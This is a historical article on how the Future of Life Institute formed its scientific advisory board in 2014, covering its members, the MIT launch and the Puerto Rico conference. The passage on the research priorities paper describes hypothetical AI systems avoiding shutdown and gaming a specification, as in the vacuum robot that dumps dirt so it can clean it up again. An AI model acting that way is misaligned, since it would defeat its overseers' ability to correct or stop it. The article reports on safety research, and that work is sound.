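# The Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board: its formation and members in 2014

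## How did FLI's founders gather an advisory board in 2014?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Five people founded it in the Boston area in 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, and two doctoral students, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. By mid-June they had a scientific advisory board that included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the geneticist George Church and the actors Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman. Volunteers still did all the institute's work.

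An advisory board is a group of outsiders who lend an organisation their knowledge, their contacts and often their names. It normally has no legal power, since a nonprofit's board of directors governs the organisation. For example, when Russell joined another advisory board, at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, England, the centre announced that he would guide its researchers in their work on safe ways to develop advanced AI.

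An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Max Tegmark on the mathematical universe*, questioned Tegmark about such risks for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that does technical research on AI safety, which Muehlhauser then led. The two agreed about engineered pathogens but disagreed about nuclear war, which Muehlhauser wanted to play down as a threat to the whole species. Tegmark replied that a danger counts as existential unless we can show beyond reasonable doubt that it couldn't kill everyone. He pointed to a nuclear winter that might cool summers by about 20°C across much of the northern hemisphere, and to the pandemics and armed gangs that could follow the failed harvests. This broad view of existential risk may be one reason why FLI wanted a geneticist as well as an AI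 researcher among its advisers.

### The five founders in early 2014

Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent January 2014 touring with his first book, *Our Mathematical Universe*. In *Life 3.0*, his book about AI, Tegmark (2017) traced FLI to his New Year's resolution for 2014 to stop complaining about things without thinking seriously about what he could do about them. Wiblin and Harris (2022), introducing a podcast interview with Tegmark, dated the resolution to 1 January 2015 and said it led to FLI's first conference, in Puerto Rico. That date is almost certainly a mistake, because the conference opened on 2 January 2015 after months of preparation.

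During the tour Tegmark discussed the idea of a nonprofit with his wife, Chita-Tegmark, who according to Wikipedia's *Max Tegmark* was then a PhD student at Boston University. She insisted on a name that wasn't gloomy. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, already had the name closest to what they wanted, and they settled on "Future of Life". On 22 January, over dinner in Santa Cruz, the couple persuaded Aguirre, an old friend and a physicist at the University of California there, to join them.

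The next recruit was Tallinn, who had helped create Skype and had co-founded CSER in 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price. Tegmark called him from London in late January and explained the plan. Tegmark recalled three years later that Tallinn had agreed within an hour to fund FLI at up to $100,000 a year. In June 2014 Krakovna thanked Tallinn and a second donor, Matt Wage, for seed funding but gave no amounts.

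Krakovna was the last founder to join. She was at Harvard and had helped start Citadel, a shared house in Boston for about a dozen young people who wanted reason to play a larger part in the world. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark wanted someone to lead a team of volunteers, and they invited her to dinner less than a week after the call to Tallinn.

In this account, the team came together in about two weeks. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR, 2017), which runs workshops on reasoning, described a slower start. Tegmark, Aguirre and Tallinn had worked together on a physics conference in 2011. Tegmark, Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn attended a CFAR workshop in March 2013, and that autumn Tegmark and Tallinn visited Citadel and met Krakovna. CFAR wrote the document to show its own influence, so it may overstate the importance of the workshops. The meetings themselves are easy to believe, and they help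 explain why a single evening was enough to win over each of the last three founders.

### March or May?

Sources differ on when the Future of Life Institute was founded. CFAR gave March 2014, a date that encyclopedia entries have repeated. The institute's *Our history* gives May 2014 and lists the founding and the launch event as one entry.

The May date is easier to explain. A photograph in *Life 3.0* shows the five founders celebrating FLI's incorporation on 23 May. The next evening they held a public panel at MIT, which Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, called the official launch. CFAR attached no event to its March date, which may mean the month when volunteers began to meet and work regularly. Krakovna's undated slides, *Organizations focusing on existential risks*, fit that reading. They survey the existing groups, mention a CSER lecture of 26 February 2014, and end with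 the question of where "we" fit in. Tegmark's story would support a third date, in late January or early February, since he wrote that FLI had been born before the sushi with Krakovna was finished.

The founders could therefore approach potential advisors in FLI's name for several months before they celebrated its incorporation. They could have recruited the board at any time between the end of January and the middle of June.

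### A place beside FHI, CSER and MIRI

Krakovna also explained in the slides that the founders thought the US East Coast lacked a hub. FHI studied existential risks and technology forecasting, and MIRI worked on the mathematics of provably safe AI. The slides also covered the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a scattered group with people in New York and Washington. Krakovna proposed creating an East Coast hub that would draw in thinkers from Harvard and MIT, cooperate with "sister organizations" and take on advocacy and conferences as well as research.

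Krakovna was more specific in June 2014, when a reader asked how FLI differed from the other groups. She answered that MIRI had just decided to leave public outreach to FHI, CSER and FLI, and that of those three, FLI focused most on outreach and least on research. Another reader objected that FLI would then only be promoting conclusions that other groups had reached, and wondered whether anyone would question those conclusions. Krakovna responded by asking what questions the groups might be expected to disagree about. A third reader suggested that FLI pursue research parallel to MIRI's. She replied that the young organisation was trying not to narrow its scope too early and was also interested in research on strategy.

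FLI differed little from CSER, which by Krakovna's own summary also planned to engage leading researchers, connect experts from different fields and hold conferences. FLI could add its location, its volunteers and its reach among well-known people. Tegmark had that reach in mind in the spring of 2014, when Muehlhauser asked him in an interview how to get more research done on existential risks. He answered that more opinion leaders should understand the risks, and that more of the people who understand them should become opinion leaders. He liked to ask audiences why more of them had heard of Justin Bieber than of Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet officer he credited with preventing a nuclear attack during the Cuban Missile Crisis. He did not mention an advisory board in the interview, but a board of famous scientists and actors was a natural way to pursue his aim of creating more informed opinion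 leaders.

### Who did the recruiting

Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, credited Tegmark with assembling the board and named Russell, Church and Hawking as members. She did so in her announcement of the institute, written three weeks after the launch and listed under 14 June 2014 on LessWrong's *Future of Life Institute* page. This is the most direct evidence of who gathered the board, and she had no obvious reason to credit the wrong person. When someone later guessed that she had been the driving force behind FLI, she said it was Tegmark, who had spare time after finishing his book.

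Under the announcement, a commenter from MIRI recalled a visit by Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark during the book tour, when Tegmark said he was thinking of spending more time on existential risk and asked how he could help. The commenter had forgotten what MIRI asked for, but remembered that it was more modest than a stellar advisory board and a new organisation at MIT. If the memory is right, MIRI did not suggest the board.

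Another reader asked how FLI had got Freeman and Alda. Krakovna, one of the founders, answered that both men cared about science and the future, and that Tegmark already had connections with them. She did not say what the connections were. Television is a plausible route, since Tegmark had appeared in dozens of science documentaries by then and Alda's credits included the television series *Scientific American Frontiers*, but this is a guess.

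### The April op-ed

In April 2014, Hawking and Russell published an opinion article with Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics at MIT. They warned that AI might be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the danger. They named four small nonprofit institutes as exceptions: CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI. The blogger Wei had quoted the passage in *We should take Skynet seriously* by 22 April, a month before FLI's launch.

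*The Independent* published the article on 1 May. Its contributor note listed Tegmark's MIT post and his book but didn't mention his role in one of the four institutes recommended in the article. Tegmark later called the article FLI's first project and said it came out of brainstorming meetings at his house. By that account, Hawking and Russell were already helping with FLI's work in April, whether or not they thought of it that way. This documented collaboration makes their recruitment the easiest to understand among the advisers, but it doesn't establish whether Tegmark invited them to advise FLI before the four began writing or in the weeks afterwards.

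### Advisers in common with CSER

CSER had an advisory board before FLI did, and the two boards shared members. Moss (2014), in a notice for Cambridge's philosophy faculty on 6 May, named Hawking, Russell and Tegmark as members of CSER's board. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) also described Church as a CSER adviser when it reported on the MIT panel at the end of May. The three advisers whom Krakovna singled out in June therefore all advised CSER too.

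Some of FLI's advisers also advised CSER, and FLI may have recruited them through Tallinn, a founder of both organisations. There are other possible routes. Tegmark sat on CSER's board himself and could have approached his fellow advisers directly. Church taught at Harvard Medical School, a short distance from the founders' meetings. Cambridge later counted FLI among the organisations that CSER had influenced, in a case it submitted to the REF, the British government's assessment of university research. It also said that new centres had consulted CSER's team while working out their remits. Universities write such cases to demonstrate impact, and this one does not mention advisers.

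### The precedent at FQXi

Tegmark and Aguirre had done something similar in 2005, when they founded the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), a nonprofit that gives grants for research on basic questions in physics and cosmology. It started with $6.2 million from the John Templeton Foundation, which promotes dialogue between science and religion, and some observers wondered how independent the institute could be. In July 2006 the *Boston Globe* reported that the founders were well-respected researchers and that the "scientific advisory board" was full of top scientists. The board members' reputations were thus part of the public case for trusting a new institute with an unusual purpose.

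Two of FLI's five founders, Tegmark and Aguirre, had run a nonprofit, FQXi, with the same kind of board under the same name eight years earlier. This is good evidence that FLI's board was modeled on FQXi's, but weaker evidence about how its members were found. Wilczek is a member of FQXi and Rees sits on its current advisory council, which shows how small this circle of physicists was, but not that Tegmark or Aguirre used FQXi to find advisers for FLI.

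### What the founders said later

The founders said little about the board in their later accounts. About a decade afterwards, Aguirre told the podcast host Filan that he, Tegmark and a few others had begun thinking about transformative technologies when human-level AI seemed decades away, and had set up a nonprofit to help steer those technologies. He did not mention advisers. In CFAR's account, Krakovna guessed that FLI would probably not have taken the form it did without volunteers from Boston's rationality community. That community supplied labour, but nothing in the account connects it with Hawking or Freeman.

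*Life 3.0* covers the board's recruitment in half a line. Tegmark lists it among the "baby steps" of setting up an organisation, along with incorporating and launching a website. He writes "we" throughout, whereas Krakovna named only him. The two accounts are compatible if the founders agreed on names and Tegmark approached the candidates, though neither writer says so.

Tegmark described only one recruitment in detail, and it came after the launch. On 2 August 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Tegmark contacted him, and they spoke by phone a few weeks later. Tegmark was nervous and "starstruck". Musk agreed to join the scientific advisory board, to attend the Puerto Rico conference and perhaps to fund an AI safety research programme. They did not meet in person until that autumn, so Tegmark recruited at least one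 board member without already knowing him.

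## Who was on the board, and how did the list change?

At least five people were on FLI's scientific advisory board by mid-June 2014. Krakovna named Russell, Church and Hawking in her announcement, and a reader asked in the comments how FLI had got Alda and Freeman on board. There were probably others, since Krakovna wrote only that the board "includes" the three scientists, and the reader wasn't trying to list everyone.

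There is less evidence for May. CSER reported on the launch event on 31 May and mentioned Church, Alda and Wilczek, but didn't describe any of them as FLI advisers. The best record of the full list would be FLI's own "Who we are" page, which was online by 11 June. Wikipedia's editors cited the page with that access date, but the names in their article can't be used as the launch list. In about 2018, the citation supported a sentence about the board "as of 2017" that included Musk, whom Tegmark contacted only in August 2014. The editors had evidently updated the names and left the old date in the footnote.

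They cited two magazine articles for the same sentence. One is an interview with Tegmark that *The Atlantic* published on 9 May 2014, so some of the names may have been public two weeks before the launch. The other is Labaree's (2014) *Our science-fiction apocalypse*, a *Salon* article about experts on catastrophic risk. It came out later, since it begins by looking back on "a summer of bad news", and Wikipedia's editors date it to 5 October. CSER's website gives the date as 10 May, probably because the day and month were swapped.

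Wilczek's membership is the hardest to establish. He was probably an adviser from early on, since he co-wrote the April op-ed and spoke at the launch. But helping FLI didn't make someone an adviser. The geneticist Ting Wu and the economist Andrew McAfee also spoke on the launch panel, and neither appears in any of these accounts of the board.

### New names by January 2015

Musk is the first adviser who clearly joined after the launch. He joined in late August or September 2014, according to Tegmark's account of their phone call. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, an undated article written a few days after FLI published an open letter on AI in January 2015, lists Hawking, Musk, Rees, Church and Bostrom as members of the board.

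Musk also joined the advisory board of CSER, which is easy to confuse with FLI because FLI began in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and CSER is in Cambridge, England. CSER welcomed him in an undated notice, and much of the notice's wording also appears in The Org's *Elon Musk*, a profile on a website of organisation charts that gives his role at FLI as "Scientific Advisor". The two institutes may have used the same biography.

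Rees was on the board by 26 November 2014. *November 2014 Newsletter* (Galef, 2014) called him an "FLI advisory board member" when reporting his talk on existential risk at the Harvard Kennedy School. The mention is incidental, so Rees could have joined months earlier. He co-founded CSER with Tallinn, so he would have been an obvious person to ask at the start.

The same newsletter mentions Bostrom without any such title, but Galef also left the title off for Hawking and Russell, who had been advisers since at least June. The omission therefore isn't evidence that Bostrom was still outside the board. The Gizmodo article is the earliest firm evidence of his membership, though he may already have been a member for some time.

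Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist who works on AI, has the clearest joining date of any member. She had joined by 15 January 2015, when FLI named her as an adviser in its press release about Musk's gift, which survives in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. She had probably joined not long before, since Galef (2015) announced it as news in *January 2015 Newsletter*. FLI dates that issue to 1 February, but it refers to 22 January as still to come, so Galef probably wrote it earlier.

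### Fourteen advisers

By 2017 the board had 14 members, 13 men and one woman, according to Wikipedia. The article lists eight of the men: Russell, Church, Hawking, Wilczek, Musk, Alda, Freeman and the cosmologist Saul Perlmutter, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If Rees and Bostrom were still members, they bring the number of identified men to ten.

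The one woman was almost certainly Rossi. The Computer History Museum's undated biography, *Francesca Rossi*, lists her as a member of FLI's board and also gives her a role at the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded in 2016, so she had stayed on the board for at least a year and a half.

That leaves three men unnamed. They could be the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the physicist Alan Guth and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, but none of these accounts mentions them as advisers.

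The board had 14 members in 2017, but Musk and Rossi joined after the launch, so at most 12 of the 14 were on it in May 2014. If nobody left before 2017, the original board had at most 12 members, all of them men.

Hawking died on 14 March 2018, after nearly four years as an adviser. FLI kept his biography on its website but changed it to the past tense. FLI's *Stephen Hawking* records that he was still director of research at Cambridge's Centre for Theoretical Cosmology when he died.

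The astrophysicist Sandra Faber joined at some point in the next four years. In March 2022 Wikipedia still gave the size of the board as 14, but the editors now named both Rossi and Faber. The simplest explanation is that Faber took Hawking's place, which would make the board 12 men and two women. Or an editor may have added her name without counting again. The footnote for FLI's "Who we are" page had a new access date by then, 13 April 2020, but this is a poor guide to when she joined because the editors had previously changed the text without updating the footnote.

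The Future of Life Institute's biography *Sandra Faber* gives no joining date, but it shows that she was already close to the institute's circle. She is a professor emerita at the University of California, Santa Cruz, where Aguirre teaches, and she had written a paper with Rees on dark matter's role in the structure of galaxies. In recent years she had also turned to the long-term future of humanity.

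The table gives the earliest dated evidence of each adviser's membership. For everyone except Musk and Rossi, the date shows only when someone mentioned the membership, which may have begun long before.

| Adviser | Field | Earliest dated evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | AI | 14 June 2014 | Krakovna |
| George Church | Genetics | 14 June 2014 | Krakovna |
| Stephen Hawking | Physics | 14 June 2014 | Krakovna |
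| Alan Alda | Acting, science communication | Mid-June 2014 | Comments on Krakovna's announcement |
| Morgan Freeman | Acting, science communication | Mid-June 2014 | Comments on Krakovna's announcement |
| Elon Musk | Business | Late August or September 2014 | Tegmark, writing in 2017 |
| Martin Rees | Astronomy | 26 November 2014 | Galef |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy | January 2015 | Gizmodo |
| Francesca Rossi | AI | 15 January 2015 | Robohub |
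| Frank Wilczek | Physics | 2017 | Wikipedia |
| Saul Perlmutter | Cosmology | 2017 | Wikipedia |
| Sandra Faber | Astrophysics | March 2022 | Wikipedia |

### More physicists than AI researchers

FLI's website listed human-level AI as the institute's primary focus, according to the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015). Few of the institute's advisers did AI research. Russell was the only AI researcher among the five members known from June 2014, and Rossi became the second. Bostrom wrote about advanced AI as a philosopher.

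Physicists and astronomers were the largest group. Hawking, Wilczek, Perlmutter and Rees were four of the 11 known advisers in 2017, and the number stayed at four when Faber joined after Hawking's death. This is unsurprising for a board put together by a cosmologist, largely from people he or his co-founders already knew. Church was the only biologist among the 11.

FLI and the press emphasised different advisers. In its release about Musk's gift, FLI mentioned only Russell and Rossi and called them "AI-researchers". A Gizmodo article from the same month mentioned five advisers, none of whom was an AI researcher. FLI wanted to show that concern about AI had support inside the field, and its release highlighted the leading researchers who had signed the open letter. Rossi was more useful for that purpose than Hawking because she was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial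 Intelligence, a major meeting in the field, and associate editor in chief of one of the field's journals.

The actors were on the board as communicators. The Future of Life Institute's *Morgan Freeman* lists Freeman's occupation as "Actor, Director, Narrator & Science Communicator". Its evidence that he was a science communicator is *Through the Wormhole*, a science television series he had hosted and narrated since 2010.

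Alda fit the description much better. According to The Org's *Alan Alda*, he had worked for more than 20 years to improve public understanding of science, and had helped found a centre at Stony Brook University that teaches scientists to communicate. He also started the Flame Challenge, a yearly competition in which scientists explain a difficult concept to 11-year-olds, and had helped present the World Science Festival in New York since 2008. Krakovna had said that FLI focused more on outreach than its sister organisations did, and an experienced interviewer of scientists was arguably as useful for that as another physicist.

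The accounts of the board contain no criticism of this mix. Wikipedia's editors reported the numbers of men and women without comment.

### The list disappears

In September 2026, the Future of Life Institute's website did not list the scientific advisory board. Its *Our people* page presented a board of directors, made up of the institute's five founders, and about 40 staff. The page also linked to one about past volunteers, but it had no section for outside advisers of any kind. Mark Allworthy, the only person with "Advisor" in his title, is a member of the policy staff who works on the Middle East.

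The group's name seems to have fallen out of use before the list of members disappeared. In 2022 Wikipedia's introduction to FLI still mentioned a "board of advisors", but by May 2023 it mentioned only "advisors", with Musk as the example. FLI similarly described itself as consisting of "its Board, staff and external advisors" in an undated text that survives in PolitJobs' *Future of Life (FLI)*. It had just over 20 full-time staff when it wrote this, about half as many as in 2026. FLI therefore still counted outside advisers as part of the institute well after it had stopped depending on volunteers.

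FLI probably removed the list between March 2022 and September 2026, but it is hard to be more exact. Faber's biography, which described Rees as an "FLI Advisory Board Member", was still on the website when FLI was advertising its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. But organisations often leave old pages online after they stop linking to them, so this doesn't show that the board still existed.

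None of these pages gives a reason for the change. FLI may no longer have needed the list. In 2014 it was a new group of volunteers, and well-known advisers gave it credibility. With 40 staff and a record of its own, it has less need for its advisers' reputations. Some of the advisers continued to support FLI's campaigns. Musk signed its March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and Wilczek signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence.

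## What were advisers expected to do, and who ran the institute?

Two of FLI's founders briefly described the advisers' role in 2014. At the launch event on 24 May, Aguirre said that busy people had agreed to help and advise the institute, and that they now formed its board. In June, Krakovna wrote that the board was "not just for prestige", and that the local members attended FLI's meetings while some of the others joined its projects remotely.

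Krakovna claimed more than Aguirre did, because she described people who turned up, while the busy people Aguirre described could have kept their promise with one phone call a year. She was writing to attract volunteers and donors, so she had a reason to make the board sound active. But she limited her claim to "some" of the members who lived elsewhere, so others may have done nothing.

Her local members probably included Church, who taught at Harvard Medical School, and Wilczek, who taught at MIT. Russell worked in Berkeley and Hawking in England, so they would have had to help from a distance.

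Neither founder mentioned what duties advisers had, how long they would serve, or whether they could vote or would be paid. The institute's bylaws might cover these points, as might a charter for the advisory board, if the founders wrote one.

### Directors and advisers

The word "board" caused confusion from the start. Shortly before the launch, the Future of Humanity Institute's announcement of the event called Tallinn, Church, Alda and Wilczek "board members", although Tallinn sat on a different board from the other three. It listed McAfee and Wu separately, as "other speakers". The announcement is good evidence that Wilczek was an adviser by May 2014, three years before the date of Wikipedia's list.

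FLI's tax return for 2014 listed Tegmark as president, Chita-Tegmark as treasurer, Krakovna as secretary, and Aguirre and Tallinn as directors, according to a summary in ProPublica's *Nonprofit Explorer*. A nonprofit's directors control its money, appoint its officers and are legally responsible for how it operates. American charities name their directors and officers, including unpaid ones, on this yearly return, called Form 990. None of the known advisers appears in the 2014 summary or in any later one up to 2024.

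The five founders are still FLI's directors, though some have changed jobs. According to FLI, Aguirre is now president and chief executive, Tegmark is chair and Chita-Tegmark is secretary. In its timeline, FLI credits its founding to "our board members", which must mean these five and not the advisers.

FHI also described FLI as "at MIT", and Russell wrote on his website that it was "at Harvard/MIT". Those phrases fit where the founders met, but FLI was a separate charity with its own directors. In the same passage, Russell said he served on the advisory boards of CSER and FLI, but he didn't explain what either role involved.

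### An institute of volunteers

FLI raised $201,329 in 2014, all of it from donations, and spent only $22,410. It reported no salaries that year, for its officers or anyone else, and none until 2021. Given such low spending, FLI is very unlikely to have paid its advisers a fee.

Krakovna coordinated the volunteers, according to a passage from FLI's website preserved on Longterm Wiki. Their work centred on brainstorming meetings, where local scientists and members of Boston's rationality community discussed current and possible projects. Smaller groups met separately to work on particular projects, and a few volunteers helped remotely. Anyone could send suggestions for projects, talks or research questions to FLI's "idea bank", though Krakovna warned that the group could pursue only a fraction of them.

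FLI's projects in June 2014 included improving Wikipedia's articles on existential risk and bringing AI researchers together to write safety guidelines and make AI safety a more mainstream subject. An adviser who came to a meeting would have discussed plans like these. Krakovna wrote that FLI's location allowed it to involve Harvard and MIT researchers in its "brainstorming and decision-making", so Church or Wilczek may have influenced which projects it chose. Any influence would have been informal, since the directors had the final say.

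The Future of Life Institute's *Past Volunteers* lists 11 people, including Galef, who wrote the newsletters, and János Kramár, who helped as a researcher and event organiser. Kramár had a master's degree in statistics from Harvard and had worked for a year in algorithmic trading. Another early member, Richard Mallah, headed AI research at the software company Cambridge Semantics and still works for the institute. Kramár and Mallah did much of the background work for the institute's first conference and its research agenda.

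### The Puerto Rico conference

The conference took place in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. AI researchers from universities and companies met with economists, lawyers and ethicists to discuss which research would help people benefit from AI safely. The event probably grew out of the June plan to gather AI researchers.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), two advisers, Russell and Rossi, sat on the conference's 11-person scientific organising committee. Tegmark was also on the committee, and he, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark and Krakovna were among the seven local organisers. Tallinn, FLI and CSER provided money and organisational support.

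The programme shows what each of the four advisers present did. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet of attendees' biographies, shows how the organisers introduced them. An "intelligence explosion" is rapid, sustained self-improvement by an AI system.

| Adviser | Part in the conference | Introduced as |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Organising committee; opening talk on the long-term future of AI | Berkeley professor and textbook author |
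| Francesca Rossi | Organising committee; panel on when and how people might create human-level AI | Padova professor and president of an AI conference |
| Nick Bostrom | Talk in the session on an intelligence explosion | Oxford professor and director of FHI |
| Elon Musk | Talk in the session on an intelligence explosion | Founder of SpaceX and co-founder of Tesla |

The booklet doesn't mention that any of the four advised FLI, although it gives the FLI connection for all five founders, for Kramár and for Mallah. Whoever compiled it evidently thought a biography should mention founding the institute or volunteering for it, but not advising it. The attendees may have supplied their own text, in which case the advisers themselves left out their role.

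Russell and Rossi would have been natural choices for the committee even without ties to FLI. Most of the other members had no recorded tie to FLI, including the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson was also on the committee and gave an opening talk, but nothing from the conference identifies him as an adviser.

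Rossi may have done this work before she became an adviser. The first dated mention of her as an adviser is from ten days after the conference, and she must have joined the committee earlier. She had a fellowship at Harvard that year, so she could have attended FLI's meetings in person.

Neither the booklet nor the caption of the group photograph lists Church, Hawking, Wilczek, Alda, Freeman or Rees. There was little need for a geneticist or an actor at a conference on AI, but the absence of Hawking and Wilczek is more interesting because both had signed the April op-ed about AI. The organisers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, so there is little record of what the four advisers who came said.

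### The research priorities paper

The clearest example of Russell's work for FLI is a paper on research that could make AI more reliable and more useful to society. He drafted it with Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at FHI. In its version of 23 January 2015, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) credits Kramár and Mallah with "major input" and thanks Rossi, Brynjolfsson, Aguirre and more than a dozen others for comments.

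The paper has a section on near-term questions, such as how automation affects jobs and who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. It also covers the more distant prospect of systems that outperform people at most mental tasks. For the technical work, the three authors distinguished verification, which means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, from validity, which means making sure that a system doesn't behave badly even though it meets those requirements. They gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, when the designer should have asked for a clean floor. The robot could satisfy the instruction by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt.

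The other two technical areas were security against people who might tamper with a system, and control, which covers how people can correct or stop a system once it is running. The authors warned that control becomes harder with very capable systems, because a system pursuing a task has a reason to avoid anything that would prevent it from finishing, including being switched off.

Russell's expertise shows in parts of the paper that a celebrity lending his name to an institute could not have contributed. The vacuum cleaner example comes from his textbook with Norvig. The paper also recommends inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what a person wants from what they do, and cites Russell's early work on the method.

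It is less clear that he wrote them as an adviser. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) included short notes about themselves in the *AI Magazine* version. Tegmark's note identifies him as FLI's president, while Russell's lists his post at Berkeley, his prizes and his textbook, but not his place on FLI's board. Academics usually sign papers with their main job, so the omission is weak evidence that he wasn't writing as an adviser. The paper was still an FLI project in substance, because its drafters used comments from people at the Puerto Rico conference and it was the basis for FLI's open letter on AI, which gathered more than 8,000 signatures.

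So an adviser in California had worked with FLI's president and two of its members in Boston on one of its main projects. Krakovna had described something similar in June, when she mentioned advisers who took part remotely. The paper came at least six months after she wrote, so it can't confirm what advisers were doing in June. The April op-ed is better evidence for that period, though nobody has recorded how its four authors divided the writing.

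### Musk's $10 million

On 15 January 2015, ten days after the conference ended, FLI announced that Musk would give $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI would run the programme and accept applications from around the world. According to CSER (2015), most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to related work in economics, law, ethics and policy.

Musk had been an adviser for several months by then, if Tegmark's account of their phone call is right. FLI's announcement, as Robohub reproduced it, named Russell and Rossi as advisers but not Musk. *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015), a short notice on FLI's website a week later, didn't describe him as an adviser either. CSER called him "CSER advisor Elon Musk" in its headline, although FLI was running the programme.

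FLI may have thought that a gift from an outsider would impress readers more. Musk was acting as a donor; advisers had no known obligation to give money, and people who weren't advisers gave too. But his membership and his gift were connected, because Tegmark had raised both in the same call, along with the invitation to Puerto Rico. The board gave FLI a way to involve a possible donor before he had committed to giving.

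Galef's word "pledge" was more accurate than CSER's statement that Musk "has provided" the money. FLI received only $2.1 million in contributions from all donors in 2015, and its total since 2014 did not pass $10 million until 2018. Musk must therefore have paid FLI in instalments or sent some of the money to researchers by another route.

### Did the board do more than lend its name?

Most of the advisers arguably lent FLI their reputations and little else. Of the ten advisers on the board by mid-January 2015, six had no recorded part in the conference or the paper. Church, Wilczek and Alda had at least taken part in the launch event, and Hawking had co-signed the op-ed. Freeman has no recorded task from the first year. The advisers who did the most on AI were already prominent in the subject, and FLI got similar help from people who never joined the board.

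However, advice rarely leaves a public record. Church could have attended a dozen meetings, or Hawking could have commented on a draft by email, without outsiders knowing. Krakovna was in a position to know who attended, and she made her claim in a public forum where members of FLI's circle could have corrected her.

Her claim is well supported for Russell, who helped with an article, a conference and a research agenda within about nine months. It is plausible for Church and Wilczek, who lived nearby. There is too little evidence to judge it for the other advisers of June 2014.

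The advisers' prestige was also useful in itself to an institute with no paid staff. When Musk explained his gift, he cited the "leading AI researchers" who had said that AI safety was important, and said he agreed with them. Russell had helped write the research agenda that accompanied their letter.

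## What part did advisers play in the launch event at MIT?

Three advisers helped launch FLI publicly on 24 May 2014. Alda moderated a panel of five speakers, including Church and Wilczek, in MIT's auditorium 10-250. The other speakers were FLI co-founder Tallinn and two guests, McAfee and Wu.

The event began at 7 pm. *The Future of Technology* (2014), a notice from the Personal Genetics Education Project (pgEd), which Wu directed, listed 9 pm as the end time. Susan Hockfield, a former president of MIT, welcomed the audience. Tegmark then compared Justin Bieber with Vasili Arkhipov, a comparison he liked to make that spring. The other founders gave their introductions next, including Aguirre's remark about the busy people who had agreed to advise FLI, and then the panel started.

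### The six people on stage

The table combines each person's tie to FLI with the topics and biographies that Tegmark gave on the institute's event page.

| Person | Tie to FLI | Topic | Biography on the event page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Alda | Adviser | Moderator | Actor, writer, director and science communicator |
| George Church | Adviser | Synthetic biology | Harvard geneticist who started the Personal Genome Project |
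| Frank Wilczek | Adviser | Near-term AI and autonomous weapons | MIT physicist and Nobel laureate |
| Jaan Tallinn | Founder | Long-term AI and "singularity scenarios" | Founding engineer of Skype who funds work on existential risk |
| Andrew McAfee | Guest | The "second machine age", economic bounty and disparity | Associate director of MIT's Center for Digital Business |
| Ting Wu | Guest | Personal genetics | Harvard geneticist and director of pgEd |

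FLI chose these topics before the event. pgEd copied them from FLI's website into its own notice, apparently on 9 May, and FLI kept the same list when it later put the video and transcript online. The list therefore shows what FLI wanted each speaker to discuss, but the speakers didn't always keep to it.

Church, who had invented machines that make DNA, was there to talk about synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological systems. But he discussed physical and intelligence risks as well as biological ones, and paired them with opportunities. He also compared the human brain, which uses about 20 watts of power, with Watson, the IBM computer that had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and used 200,000 watts.

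That is a ratio of 10,000 to one, which suggests computers were still far less efficient than the brain. But Watson had won anyway, so the gap is poor evidence about what machines would be able to do.

Wilczek's topic was further from his own research. He had won his Nobel Prize for work on the strong nuclear force, but FLI asked him to cover near-term AI and autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. He had co-written the April op-ed on AI, though.

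Alda's job suited his role on the board as a science communicator, because he had to lead a discussion among two geneticists, a physicist, an economist and an engineer in front of an audience.

### How much of the evening was about AI?

Two of the five speakers had AI as their assigned topic, and two had genetics. The fifth, McAfee, had the "second machine age", his name for a period in which digital technology takes over mental work much as steam engines took over physical work, so his subject overlapped with AI. The programme gave biology nearly as much room as AI, which fits the founders' broad view of existential risk.

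None of the five panelists was an AI researcher. Russell, the only AI researcher among the advisers known from that spring, wasn't on the panel. Tallinn, a founder and donor, covered the long-term future of AI, the subject closest to what became FLI's main concern. His topic included the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer predict or control what follows. This was the most speculative subject of the evening, while the advisers had topics on which it was easier to point to existing technology.

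A week later, CSER summarised the discussion in one sentence, which listed personal genetics, AI and how scientists can advocate for safe technological progress. It didn't mention any disagreement among the speakers, but this is weak evidence that they agreed, because the summary is so short and Tallinn had also co-founded CSER.

### What the public learned about the board

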